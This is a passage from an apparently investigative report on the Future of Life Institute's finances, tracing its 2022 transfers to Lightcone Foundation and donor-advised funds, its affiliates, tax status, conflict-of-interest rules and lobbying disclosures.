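Lightcone's only grant that year was $10 million to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Lightcone stated in its return that it had set up the fund and "closely advises and monitors" how the money is distributed. FLI had probably done the same with the $10 million it paid the community foundation in 2021. FLI's stated purpose for that payment was "charitable work in support of FLI's mission", and Lightcone described its grant in the same words, with its own initials in place of FLI's.

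Public records don't trace the money past this point because of how sponsors report. Once Lightcone has paid the community foundation, it has nothing further to report about that grant. The community foundation files a single return for all its accounts, which lists the organizations it paid but not the account each payment came from. If it gave $200,000 to a university on Lightcone's advice, a reader could find the grant in the community foundation's return but could not connect it to Lightcone. Nor could the reader tell whether Lightcone's $10 million was still in the account.

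The donors behind gifts to FLI can also be hard to identify. InfluenceWatch lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation among FLI's funders, but the listing does not show which of the foundation's account holders recommended the gifts.

Lightcone's return could also mislead a reader about this $10 million. As a supporting organization, Lightcone had to report how much support it gave to the charity it exists to serve, and it entered $10 million beside FLF's name. FLF did not receive this money. Its contributions for 2022 exactly match FLI's grant, so they cannot include another $10 million. Lightcone added a note saying it had made grants in support of FLF's mission, which is the same as its own. That may satisfy the tax rules, but anyone who reads the figure without the note will think FLF received the $10 million.

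FLI has named a few grants that may have come from such a fund. *2022 Grants*, a page on its website, lists some of the grants it awarded to institutions that year, including support for a project at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, and for the AI Policy Hub at the University of California, Berkeley. Neither institution is among the five recipients in the table above. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation may have paid them on FLI's advice, which would explain how FLI could award the grants without listing them on its return. An affiliate could also have paid them, or FLI could have paid them in a later year.

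FLI has since been more forthcoming about money that passes through the community foundation. When FLI paid the foundation $2.5 million in 2024, it named the intended beneficiaries in its tax return. Four were organizations (Encode, Tarbell, The Elders and the Collective Intelligence Project), and the rest of the money was for academic studies of the effects of nuclear war. That payment was for specific projects and perhaps not for a donor-advised fund, but FLI and Lightcone could still publish a similar list for the earlier $20 million.

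### How much the group had left

The gift's recorded value of $665.8 million is a poor guide to FLI's resources, and so is FLI's own balance sheet after 2022. Combining FLI's funds with those of Lightcone and FLF gives a better estimate. At the end of 2022, FLI had $11.6 million, Lightcone had $147.7 million and FLF had $25.0 million, for a total of $184.3 million, or 28% of the gift's recorded value.

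This total is a minimum for the group. If an affiliate received the missing $180.9 million and still had all of it at the end of the year, the total was about $365 million, or 55% of the gift's recorded value. Money left in donor-advised funds could add as much as $20 million, although the sponsor would own it. The smaller affiliates had some assets too.

The range is wide, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the one gap in the list of grants. It applies to the end of 2022. Markets, grants and spending have changed the figure since, so it is not an estimate of what the group has today.

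### Why FLI moved the money

FLF, a new charity that needed an operating budget, said its share, $25 million in cash, would pay for research and operations from 2023 on.

FLI said only that the much larger grant to Lightcone was to establish a related organization. The closest thing to a reason is on FLI's finances page, which says that part of Buterin's gift "serves as an endowment" and gives FLI long-term stability and independence. An earlier version made the same point more briefly, and neither mentions Lightcone or the 2022 transfers.

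The endowment explanation fits Lightcone's record of investing nearly everything, hiring nobody and making one grant. It also fits FLI's income in 2024, almost all of which ($21.05 million) came from related organizations.

The tax returns and FLI's website seem inconsistent about whether there is an endowment. On Form 990, charities must report whether they hold an endowment, either themselves or through a related organization, including money their boards have chosen to set aside. Lightcone answered no for 2022. FLI answered no for 2024, although it wrote on its website that it had covered that year's shortfall "out of our endowment". The answers may be mistakes, or FLI may use the word more loosely on its website than in its tax returns.

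The wish for an endowment also explains only why FLI would keep the money, not why it would move it to another charity. FLI's board could have set aside the same investments within FLI, where Krakovna would still have had a vote and one return would have covered everything.

Tax status may be part of the answer, though this is an inference. With Buterin's gift included, the public share of FLI's support for 2017 to 2021 was at most about 4%, too low even for the more lenient 10% test. FLI could perhaps have excluded the gift as an unusual grant, but not the income from investing it. In 2022 FLI received $4.4 million in dividends and interest and only $21,898 in donations. After a few more years like that, it could have lost its status as a publicly supported charity.

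Supporting organizations don't face this risk. Lightcone was a Type II supporting organization from the start, and FLI later became one. On their 2022 returns, Lightcone listed FLI as a Type II supporting organization, but FLF listed it as publicly supported. By 2024, FLI reported on its own return that it was a Type II organization supporting FLF, which it had set up two years earlier.

Tax status explains why the group wanted a charity of this type, but not why it wanted two, because FLI could have kept the investments itself once it was a supporting organization. One possible reason is legal protection. FLI campaigns against powerful companies and may get sued, and a claim against FLI would not automatically reach investments that belong to Lightcone. Many organizations separate their savings from their operations for this reason. FLI has not said that this was its reason, and the arrangement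 would also suit directors who preferred to have less money on FLI's public balance sheet.

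## What the accounts show about the affiliated organizations

Since 2023, FLI has kept only small reserves and has relied on its affiliates for nearly all its income. In 2025 it received $45,197,838 from Lightcone, more than 99% of its revenue, according to its accounts for that year. All other donors together gave $36,821, enough to cover about seven hours of FLI's spending.

In effect, Lightcone's board now sets FLI's budget. In 2022 that board had the same members as FLI's, except for Krakovna. The 2025 accounts confirm only that Aguirre still sits on Lightcone's board.

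### How FLI came to depend on Lightcone

FLI began 2023 with $11.6 million and ended it with $1.2 million. It sold almost all its investments and spent $16.3 million, including $6.5 million on a second grant to Lightcone. That year it also received $4.25 million in investments from a donor, probably Lightcone, that its *Audited Financial Statements* do not name. In 2024 FLI received another $21.05 million in investments, and its tax return attributes exactly that amount to related organizations.

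If Lightcone did give the $4.25 million, the two charities sent each other money within the same year. The accounts include no explanation. The reason may just be timing, since FLI could have finished transferring its savings early in 2023 and then needed money to operate before December.

| Amounts in $ millions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions from affiliates | 4.25 (probably) | 21.05 | 45.20 |
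| Other contributions | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Spending | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 1.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Days of that year's spending covered by net assets | 27 | 107 | 34 |

Even 34 days is a generous estimate, because about a quarter of the $4.3 million was money that affiliates owed FLI. Its $2.9 million in cash would have lasted 23 days.

FLI's auditors expressed no doubt that it could carry on for another year, which is reasonable as long as Lightcone keeps funding it. But a dispute on Lightcone's board would now affect FLI quickly. If Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark can still block Lightcone's decisions together, they could stop a payment, and FLI would have to find other money or cut back within weeks. There is no sign of such a dispute.

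Ordinary donors have no comparable leverage. FLI did no fundraising in 2025, and it would hardly notice if every one of them stopped giving.

### What FLI spent in 2025

FLI's spending rose by $28.8 million in 2025, to more than two and a half times the 2024 figure. Grants made up about two thirds of the increase.

| Amounts in $ millions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organizations | 7.3 | 26.7 |
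| Marketing and communications | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Payroll | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Legal and professional fees | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Contracts and awards | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Travel and events | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Everything else | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **17.4** | **46.2** |

Payroll grew by 41% while marketing tripled, so FLI seems to have expanded mainly by paying other people to do things.

The accounts don't name the grant recipients or the contractors, but the 2024 tax return names some of both. In Civic Intelligence's copy of the return, the largest domestic grants after the one to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation were $1.5 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. Mithril Security received $1.45 million for research on securing computing hardware, and the communications firm Bryson Gillette received $1.12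 million.

Affiliates received at least half of FLI's grant money in 2022, but they can have received very little of it in 2024. Of the named 2024 recipients, only Wise Ancestors, a conservation charity that received $169,000, is listed in FLI's 2025 accounts as having Aguirre on its board. The foreign recipients are not named, but grants to Europe totaled $331,550, so the Geneva charity received at most that amount.

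FLI's 2025 accounts list what affiliates gave FLI and what they owed it, but no grants from FLI to affiliates. Accountants normally disclose large grants to affiliates in the same note, so most or all of the $26.7 million probably went to outsiders. The 2025 tax return should show whether any of the American recipients were affiliates.

### The Future of Life Foundation

FLF incorporated in California in 2022. Its address is an office suite in Campbell, where Aguirre also keeps FLI's books. In its first year it did nothing except receive FLI's grant. Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation*, a page in a database of nonprofits, shows $10,877 in investment income, no spending and no employees for that year.

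The Future of Life Foundation (FLF)'s purpose is to create other organizations. In an early job notice, *Founder Search and Recruitment Lead*, FLF said it would first look for gaps in existing efforts to make powerful technologies safe, then decide what new organizations should exist, recruit founders, and give them money and practical help. It expected to concentrate on AI and how to govern it, and possibly also on biosecurity and nuclear technology.

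FLF's tentative plan was to help start about three to five organizations a year for five years, or 15 to 25 in all. That is ambitious for a charity with $25 million. Divided equally, the money would give each new organization between $1 million and $1.7 million, before FLF paid its own staff. Either FLF expected the new organizations to find other donors soon, or it expected to receive more money itself.

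The job notice also shows how closely FLF and FLI work together. It offered a salary of $125,000 to $200,000 or more, but FLF did not say whether the person hired would be an employee of FLF or FLI.

Aguirre is FLF's president. Josh Jacobson is its chief operating officer, according to *Josh Jacobson*, a page on the website of MATS, a research training program whose board he sits on. A July 2026 summary by Parse (2026), a company that analyzes AI systems' answers, lists Tegmark, Tallinn and Chita-Tegmark as FLF board members, as they were in 2022. This is weak evidence because such summaries can repeat old information.

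By 2025 the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) was also training people directly through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which offered $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of work on AI tools that help people reason and coordinate. At those rates, ten fellows would cost up to $500,000. The databases have no return for FLF after 2022, so its total spending since then is unknown.

### FLI as a supporter of its own offshoot

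In its 2024 return, FLI gave its mission as "to support the Future of Life Foundation" (FLF) by steering technology away from extreme risks. FLI is eight years older than FLF and gave it its first $25 million, so one would expect FLF to support FLI instead.

FLI and Lightcone both declare themselves Type II supporting organizations of FLF, a tax status that requires shared control. FLI reported that a majority of its directors also made up a majority of FLF's board. According to the audited accounts for 2025, FLI still relies on this status to avoid being a private foundation.

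FLI must have adopted the arrangement in 2022 or 2023, because it reported that its governing documents name FLF, which did not exist before 2022, and that it did not change those documents significantly in 2024. Lightcone ticked a box in its first return to show that the IRS had confirmed its status in writing. FLI left the same box empty for 2024, so it may have changed its status without asking the IRS for a ruling.

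FLI reported all of its 2024 spending, $17,399,051 including salaries and rent, as support for FLF. FLF was not among the domestic organizations that received grants. On the form, FLI also said that it had supported others besides FLF, and explained that its grants advanced FLF's mission, which is the same as its own.

The arrangement depends on FLF remaining a public charity in its own right. FLF claims that status as a publicly supported charity, although it had only one donor in 2022. The tax rules give a new charity five years to broaden its support, and FLF's five years run out at the end of 2026. From 2027, it will have to pass the public support test on its record since 2023. Grants from FLI and Lightcone will do little to help it pass, because neither is publicly supported and the 2% limit applies to their grants.

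If FLF failed the test and had no other basis for public charity status, it would become a private foundation. FLI and Lightcone would then need a different public charity to support, or a different basis for their own status. The directors have time to prepare for this and may already have done so. Without FLF's later returns, an outsider cannot tell how close FLF is to passing.

### The other affiliates and their directors

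Lightcone's 2022 return contains the fullest list of the group. The copy on Siviq lists seven related organizations and the controllers of each. FLF, Lightcone and the Geneva charity are listed as controlling FLI, while FLI, Lightcone and the Geneva charity are listed as controlling FLF. The group has no parent organization, and the entries reflect the fact that the same few people run these four organizations.

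Around these four were another four charities, all incorporated in Delaware:

- the Improve the News Foundation, for free access to unbiased news
- the Beneficial AI Foundation, to help make AI beneficial
- the Civil Liberties Foundation, whose activity was "furthering civil liberties"
- the Social AI Research Institute, for nonprofit research

Lightcone listed all four core organizations as controlling each of these, and the other three Delaware charities as well.

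FLI's 2025 accounts contain a different list. It includes seven nonprofits that have FLI's executive director, Aguirre, on their boards, plus the Beneficial AI Foundation, which is listed because it owed FLI money.

| Affiliate in the 2025 accounts | Purpose | Known directors | Owed to FLI at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Foundation (FLF) | Starting new organizations | Aguirre; in 2022 also Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn | $959,308 |
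| Lightcone Foundation | Holding investments and funding FLI | Aguirre; in 2022 also Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn | None listed |
| Future of Life Europe | Grantmaking, if this is the Geneva charity | Aguirre | None listed |
| Future of Life Asia | Not stated | Aguirre | None listed |
| Future of Life Action and Research | Not stated | Aguirre | $2,883 |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | Helping to make AI beneficial | Tegmark | $163,034 |
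| Wise Ancestors | Conserving biodiversity | Aguirre | None listed |
| Windfall Trust | Not stated | Aguirre | None listed |

The accounts do not explain what the last of these does, though its name recalls proposals to share unusually large profits from AI. Future of Life Europe is probably the Geneva charity under a shorter name, but it could be a separate body.

Wise Ancestors seems to be the same organization as the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance, or at least an offshoot of it. Kindora lists the purpose of FLI's 2022 grant to the alliance as launching "the Wise Ancestors platform". Civic Intelligence lists an Anthony Aguirre on the alliance's board in 2024, but the site matches people by name alone, so this could be a different man. Lightcone did not list the alliance as a related organization in 2022, and a single shared director would not make it one. The same applies to the Windfall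 Trust, where Aguirre's seat is the only known link.

Three charities on Lightcone's 2022 list are missing from the 2025 accounts: Improve the News, the Civil Liberties Foundation and the Social AI Research Institute. They may have closed or left the group, but more likely the note omits them because Aguirre has no seat on their boards and they had no unpaid balances with FLI. The note does not mention Tegmark's other boards.

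The two lists together give twelve organizations, including FLI, if Future of Life Europe and the Geneva charity are the same organization. Nobody has published the full boards of all twelve. In the 2025 accounts, Aguirre has roles at more of them than anyone else. He runs FLI's staff, leads FLF and helps direct the charity that funds FLI.

### What the organizations owe one another

The affiliates also share staff and expenses. FLI pays some of their payroll and other costs under cost-sharing agreements, and they reimburse FLI. FLF also pays for consultants who work for FLI.

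The unpaid balances have grown each year. The Future of Life Institute's accounts for 2022 and 2023 show none at the end of 2022.

| End of year | Affiliates owed FLI | FLI owed affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0 | $0 |
| 2023 | $135,815 | $246,251 |
| 2024 | $551,333 | $286,738 |
| 2025 | $1,125,225 | $430,343 |

At the end of 2025, FLI and FLF owed each other money, with FLF owing FLI a net $528,965. These sums are small relative to FLI's budget and normal for charities that share an office. However, they include only what was unpaid on December 31. If FLF settles its bill every few months, FLI may have advanced several times as much for FLF's payroll over the year. The accounts don't give an annual total.

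The Beneficial AI Foundation's debt to FLI is substantial relative to its assets. The foundation had about $721,000 in assets in 2024, and a year later it owed FLI $163,034, equal to 23% of that amount. Tegmark runs the foundation and chairs FLI, so FLI has in effect been lending money to its chairman's other charity. The notes include no interest terms or repayment date. Tegmark gains nothing personally if the foundation does not pay him, and the debt may be a late bill, but directors without a role in both charities should review it.

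Lightcone appears to have operated without support from the related organizations. For 2022, it reported sharing no staff or premises with them and reimbursing none of their costs. Its directors, or outside managers paid from the investment returns, presumably managed its nearly $148 million in investments.

### What the group has now

Any estimate of the group's present wealth has to start from the end of 2022, because neither Siviq nor Grantable's *Lightcone Foundation* has a later return for Lightcone. Cause IQ's data for FLF also stop at 2022. *Lightcone Foundation* lists the form for private foundations as the source of its figures, but Siviq's copy of the return is clearly an ordinary Form 990.

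The two charities may still have filed their returns. The IRS received FLF's 2022 return in November 2023, so on the same schedule it would have received the 2024 return in November 2025, and databases often lag behind. FLI's own 2024 return is widely available, but the returns that would show most of the group's money are not. Charities must give copies of their three latest returns to anyone who asks, so a reader could request them.

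Until then, the payments to FLI allow a rough calculation for Lightcone, assuming that Lightcone provided all the affiliates' money that reached FLI and paid nobody else.

| Lightcone, estimated | $ millions |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the end of 2022 | 147.7 |
| Grant from FLI in 2023 | +6.5 |
| Probable gift to FLI in 2023 | −4.25 |
| Probable gifts to FLI in 2024 | −21.05 |
| Gifts to FLI in 2025 | −45.2 |
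| **Left at the end of 2025, before investment returns** | **83.7** |

Lightcone held mostly publicly traded securities, so it probably earned some return on them in those three years. If its investments returned 5% a year and the payments fell in the middle of each year, it would have had about $105 million left. At 10% a year it would have had $128 million.

FLI had another $4.3 million. FLF had $25.0 million at the end of 2022 and could have spent any amount of it since. Together, the three charities therefore had between $88 million and $157 million at the end of 2025. The low figure assumes no investment returns and that FLF had spent all its money, and the high one assumes 10% returns and that FLF had spent none. The true figure could be below this range if Lightcone also made large grants outside the group.

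The group could have much more money than this, mainly because the databases do not name the recipients of $180.9 million that FLI granted in 2022. If all of it went to the Geneva charity and is still there, the range rises to roughly $270 million to $340 million. Some of the $20 million paid into the Silicon Valley Community Foundation may also be unspent.

FLF may have received more than its first grant. Impala, a database of nonprofits and their funders, lists FLI's $25 million as 32% of FLF's funding, which implies a total of about $78 million. The free version of the page does not show who gave most of the other $53 million. If Lightcone did, the money only moved within the group, and the estimate for the group stays the same. If an outside donor did, the group may have up to $53 million more. Impala also seems to date FLI's grant to 2024, when FLI reported no grant to FLF, so Impala's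 figures need checking against FLF's returns.

In 2025, Lightcone paid FLI roughly 30% of what it held at the start of the year, about six times the 5% that a private foundation has to pay out. At that pace, the remaining money would last two or three years, so Lightcone is not spending like a charity meant to last forever. This counts against the suspicion that the directors moved the money to keep it unspent.

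The directors' plans are less clear. FLI's spending in 2025 may have been exceptional. The directors may want to use up the money soon, perhaps because they think the next few years will decide how AI turns out. Or the group may have more money than the available records show, perhaps in Geneva. The last possibility deserves some weight, because a board that wanted long-term stability would be unlikely to more than double its spending with only two or three years of money left.

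### Why charities use several organizations

Most of this has ordinary explanations. A charity often needs a local organization to employ people or make grants abroad, which would explain the affiliates in Europe and Asia. Separate incorporation limits legal risk. It also makes it easier for a new project such as the Windfall Trust to attract donors who would not give to FLI, and to survive if FLI stops supporting it.

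Lobbying may be another reason. FLI could spend up to $1 million on lobbying in 2024, and it spent $401,201. The limit cannexceed $1 million however large the charity becomes, so the growth in FLI's budget did not raise it in 2025. Some other types of nonprofit can lobby without a fixed limit. Judging by its name, Future of Life Action and Research could be one of them, but the accounts do not give its legal form.

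None of these reasons requires the group's members to report their finances separately. FLI reported for 2024 that its audit covered only FLI, and Lightcone reported the same for itself in 2022. The group could instead publish combined accounts, which would leave out payments between members and give one total for what the group owns and another for what it spends on outsiders.

Without combined accounts, even correct accounts can mislead. FLI's income was whatever Lightcone chose to send, so its 2025 deficit of $810,594 does not show whether the group was spending beyond its means. Another $1 million from Lightcone would have turned the deficit into a surplus without adding to the group's combined net assets.

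## What the Institute discloses about itself

FLI publishes more about its finances than American law requires, but the most useful documents are on the German parliament's website. Because FLI lobbies members of the Bundestag, it is listed in Germany's public lobbying register, where it posts its audited accounts and names its main donor. On its own finances page, it describes the same income quite differently and does not mention Lightcone.

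### Two versions of the finances page

FLI rewrote its finances page between June and mid-July 2026. An archived copy from June gives figures for 2024, and one from July 15 has the text that was still online in November. The auditors signed the 2025 accounts on June 16, which probably prompted the change.

| | Copy from June 2026 | Copies from July and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | About $17 million in 2024, unaudited, in percentages | $46,192,000 in 2025, from the audited accounts, in dollars |
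| Income | $85,000 from "individual and new donors" | No figure |
| Source of the rest | "our endowment" | "our funds functioning as an endowment" |
| Policy positions | The board and staff decide them | Staff develop them, and the board makes sure they fit the mission |
| Tallinn | An exception to the rule that donors do not influence positions | One of five directors, under the same conflict policy as the others |
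| Donors refused | Big Tech and companies seeking to build artificial general intelligence | The same, with Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI named, and all governments |

The new spending table is a clear improvement, since every line is within about $1,000 of the audited accounts. FLI could have replaced the unaudited 2024 figures sooner, because it had posted that year's audited accounts in Germany by February 2026. It has also added a link to its latest Form 990.

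The page now discloses less about income. For 2024, FLI gave a figure of $85,000, close to the $86,620 it reported on its tax return as contributions from outside the group. For 2025, FLI gives no figure and says only that it "engaged in limited fundraising". The equivalent figure would have been $36,821.

FLI also raised its count of donations since 2014 from more than 1,500 to more than 1,800. The old count was out of date. A profile of FLI on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives 1,500 as the total up to December 2022.

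### Whose endowment it is

FLI's audited accounts show that its 2025 income nearly matched its spending and came almost entirely from Lightcone. The accounts record the Lightcone money as a contribution, but the website describes it as an endowment, and the finances page gives the impression that FLI had little income that year and lived off its savings.

FLI's own small reserves do not appear to be an endowment. American accounting rules require a charity to describe its endowment funds in the notes to its accounts, including any that its board has chosen to set aside. The notes to FLI's 2025 accounts do not describe any.

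"Our endowment" is defensible as everyday speech. The money presumably came from Buterin's gift to FLI, many of the same people have controlled both, and it pays for FLI's work. But FLI has no evident legal right to the money, and Lightcone's directors can refuse a request for it. A donor deciding whether FLI needs money would want to know this, as well as the size of the endowment, which FLI doesn't disclose.

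The omission is odd because FLI names other donors. On the current page it names Musk, Buterin and Tallinn, and quotes a donor called Erik Otto. FLI could explain in one more sentence that a separate charity called Lightcone holds the endowment and shares directors with FLI.

### What FLI tells Germany and the European Union

In its current entry in the German lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), FLI names Lightcone as the source of between €38.46 million and €38.47 million in 2025, out of total donations of at most €38.5 million. It describes the money as an unrestricted donation. Registrants are asked to name donors who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the total, so some quite large gifts could go unnamed. In 2025, however, FLI's donations from all other sources came to at most €40,000.

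Lightcone gave all or almost all of the $21.05 million that FLI received from related organizations in 2024. FLI reported the amount in its US tax return for that year but withheld the donor's name. In the February 2026 version of its Lobbyregister entry, FLI lists between €20.20 million and €20.21 million from Lightcone for 2024, or between $21.03 million and $21.05 million at the exchange rate implied by FLI's total donations.

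FLI seems to have used the website's definition of income in the EU Transparency Register, the European Union's list of organizations that try to influence its policies. According to InfluenceWatch, which consulted FLI's entry in May 2024, FLI declared income of $624,714 for 2023, $600,000 of it from one individual, and said that Buterin's gift had covered the rest of its spending. But the 2023 accounts that FLI posted in Germany show $4,874,714 in donations.

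The gap is exactly $4,250,000, the value of the investments that probably came from Lightcone that year. Leaving them out makes sense if FLI saw them as Buterin's money coming back, which strengthens the case that Lightcone was the donor. The individual who gave $600,000 remains unidentified.

The German entries also support FLI's statement that it takes no government money. FLI declared no public grants above €10,000 in either 2024 or 2025.

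Both versions of the entry also clear up a little of the confusion over FLI's officers. They list Tegmark as president, Chita-Tegmark as secretary and Aguirre as treasurer, as the 2023 tax return does. FLI updated the entry on June 30, 2026, so either Tegmark was still president that day or nobody had corrected the title.

### The rules on conflicts of interest

FLI's board adopted the current conflict policy in February 2024, more than a year after the large transfers of 2022. Its definition of a conflict is much broader than the tax form's, which covers only financial gain. The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) defines a *potential conflict* as a personal, professional or financial interest, or a duty to another organization, that might influence or appear to influence someone's judgment. It becomes an actual *conflict of interest* when the person can't reasonably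 be expected to judge independently.

The procedure for directors, officers and committee members runs as follows:

1. The person tells the board or committee about the potential conflict and gives all the important facts. If the person stays silent, any colleague who knows about it should speak up.
2. The person may argue that no conflict exists, but must then leave the meeting. The remaining members decide whether there is one.
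3. If they find a conflict, the person may provide information about the transaction and must leave again before the final discussion and vote.
4. The remaining members consider whether the transaction is in FLI's interest, whether it is fair, and whether FLI could get better terms with reasonable effort.

Stricter rules apply to pay. Anyone who gets a substantial part of their income from FLI, "directly or indirectly", may not help set the pay of directors, officers or other influential people. "Indirectly" presumably covers a director whose spouse is paid by FLI. When it sets pay, the board must use data on comparable jobs and record who was present and how the votes went.

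A related organization paid Tegmark in 2024, and it may also have set his pay under a clause on shared employees. The clause allows FLI's board to let another organization set the pay of someone who works for both, if the board first finds that the other organization has sound procedures. If FLI used this clause, its subcommittee of independent directors did not need to approve Tegmark's salary.

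These rules are sensible for a board with occasional conflicts, but they work less well for dealings between FLI and its affiliates. If the four directors who also sat on the boards of FLF and Lightcone in 2022 still do, each has a duty to the other charity whenever FLI deals with it. If all four left the room, Krakovna would have to decide alone. The policy has no rule for this situation and does not provide for an outside decision-maker. It is also unclear whether directors with the same potential conflict may vote on one another's conflicts.

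The board probably concludes that duties to charities with the same mission do not conflict, which the policy allows. Under the policy, a joint project with an organization where a director holds a position is not a conflict "by itself", and a director may sit on the board of another nonprofit that seeks money from the same donors. For joint projects, the policy refers to a separate "Policy on Cooperatively-Developed Projects", which FLI does not include among the documents on its finances page.

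FLI said it identified no conflicts of interest in 2024. This policy's first example of how conflicts commonly arise is a decision about an insider's pay, so the statement fits the policy only if it leaves out the directors' own pay.

### Tallinn as donor, director and investor

FLI used to say that donors did not influence its positions, "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". It now describes him as one of five directors and says that "no other donor past or present" influences its positions. By saying "other", FLI still concedes that Tallinn has influence, but it now attributes that influence to his seat on the board instead of his money. This is reasonable, since any director should have influence.

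The claim about other donors is harder to accept because FLI's chief executive helps direct Lightcone. FLI presumably means donors from outside the group.

FLI doesn't say how much Tallinn has given. At least part of his support may have come through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes his money. The EA Forum profile lists a $500,000 gift from that fund.

Tallinn's investments are far larger than any known donation. He led the first major funding round of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, according to *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026). His stake is reportedly worth about $18 billion, or 27 times the recorded value of Buterin's gift. A 0.3% change in its value would exceed FLI's total spending in 2025. He was also an early investor in DeepMind.

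FLI turns down donations from AI companies, including Anthropic, but it has not said that it would turn down a donation from someone who became rich by owning part of Anthropic. Its policy on AI company money also doesn't mention investments. Lightcone held mostly publicly traded securities at the end of 2022, and any broad stock market fund would include Microsoft and Google's parent company.

Tallinn's public position does not seem intended to protect his shares. In a BBC interview in December 2026, he called for a halt to the training of new AI models; Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, quotes him as saying "that process needs to stop". A halt would probably hurt Anthropic, whose value depends on expected growth. It might hurt weaker rivals more, though, because he would let people keep using existing models, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could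 threaten humanity with extinction* (2026). That advantage seems unlikely to explain his view, since he funded work on AI risk long before Anthropic existed.

Still, FLI takes positions on laws that could raise or lower the value of his stake, and it is unclear how its conflict policy applies to those positions. The general standard covers "all transactions and decisions", and the definition of a potential conflict is broad enough to include $18 billion in shares. But the board must decide whether a deal is fair and on good terms, and those questions make little sense for a vote on whether to support a bill. In the yearly disclosure statement, directors list organizations that they run, work for, or own as a sole proprietor or partner, if FLI has a relationship with them. Shares in Anthropic would not obviously belong on that list.

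FLI could say whether Tallinn leaves the room when the board discusses policies that would affect Anthropic. It says he follows the same policy as everyone else, but that doesn't show whether he leaves, because no other director is known to have a comparable financial interest.

### How much FLI spends on lobbying

FLI reported spending $401,201 on lobbying in 2024, well below its $1 million limit. That was up from $89,004 in 2021, $293,683 in 2022 and $377,752 in 2023. Lobbying made up about 2% of FLI's total spending in 2024, a small share for an organization known mainly for its campaigns.

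The share is small partly because the tax definition is narrow. *Direct lobbying* means telling legislators or their staff what to do about specific legislation. *Grassroots lobbying* means urging the public to contact them about it. The definition leaves out most efforts to influence regulators, research that takes a side on a bill but presents the facts fairly, and publicity that tries to change opinion without asking people to act on a particular bill. FLI addressed its 2023 open letter to AI developers, for instance, so promoting it would mostly not count. In 2024 FLI spent $1.86 million on advertising and reported no grassroots lobbying.

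In Civic Intelligence's copy of the same return, FLI's program of policy research, outreach and advocacy cost $3,045,701, more than seven times the lobbying figure. FLI paid the law firm Dentons $439,130 for "strategic and lobbying consulting", but reported only $277,827 in lobbying fees to all outside firms. At least $161,303 of what it paid Dentons therefore fell outside the definition of lobbying.

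The amount FLI reports spending on European lobbying depends heavily on the definition used. Its EU register entry, as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*, gives €446,619 for advocacy in the European Union in 2024, including staff salaries and a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors. Six people did this work, equivalent to 3.25 full-time posts. On its American return, FLI classed $36,665 of its European spending that year as lobbying, less than a twelfth as much. Both figures could be correct, since the EU register covers attempts to influence policy in general.

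FLI's German figures are harder to explain. For 2024 it declared spending of between €40,001 and €50,000 and 0.08 of a full-time post, or about three hours a week. For 2025 it declared no spending and no staff time. Yet the same entry lists three people who lobby for FLI in Germany, including Tegmark, and describes meetings with members of the Bundestag. FLI also says in the entry that it lobbies partly through contractors. In a Lobbyregister (2025) entry from that September, a contractor lists FLI as a client and describes arranging meetings with legislators and ministry staff about a treaty on autonomous weapons.

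That contract may have ended before 2025, or FLI may have left the contractor's fees out of its own total, but otherwise the zero looks like a mistake.

In the United States, lobbyists also report their work for clients to Congress. Congress.wiki, a site that compiles these reports, lists about $450,000 in filings by Dentons for FLI through March 2026. These reports use another definition of lobbying, and adding them to the tax figures would count some work twice.

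### What readers can find, request or not see

FLI's 2024 return contains the phrase "available upon request", presumably in answer to a question about its governing documents, conflict policy and financial statements. FLI has since made the conflict policy and financial statements easy to find, but not the governing documents.

| Availability | Information |
|---|---|
| On FLI's website | Spending by category for 2025; the conflict policy; the latest Form 990; annual reports for 2022 to 2024 |
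| In public registers | Audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 and Lightcone's name (Germany); advocacy spending and staff (EU); lobbyists' reports (US Congress) |
| On request | Governing documents; the three latest Form 990s |
| Not published by FLI, as far as the available records show | Board minutes and votes; directors' yearly disclosure statements; the size of the endowment; the amount of Tallinn's donations; the policy on joint projects |

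FLI publishes its annual reports late. It posted the 2024 report in May 2026, and its *About us* page has none for 2025. The 2025 accounts were in the German register within six months of year-end, but an American reader would have little reason to look there, since FLI's finances page links to its EU entry but not its German one.

Some of the unpublished material is private for good reason. Few charities release board minutes, and directors might be less candid in their disclosure statements if anyone could read them. But the policy on joint projects contains no personal information, and publishing it would help explain how directors who serve several of these charities are supposed to handle dealings between them.

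## What the main donor, the press and critics have said

Vitalik Buterin, FLI's largest donor, disagrees with much of what it now does. On March 13, 2026, he posted a long statement on X objecting to FLI's shift in strategy toward political campaigning. He did not accuse FLI of misusing his gift or object to who sits on its board. Other critics also argue mostly about FLI's politics and donors. Very little of the criticism concerns the five founders' control of the board or the marriage between two of them.

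### The gift Buterin thought he was making

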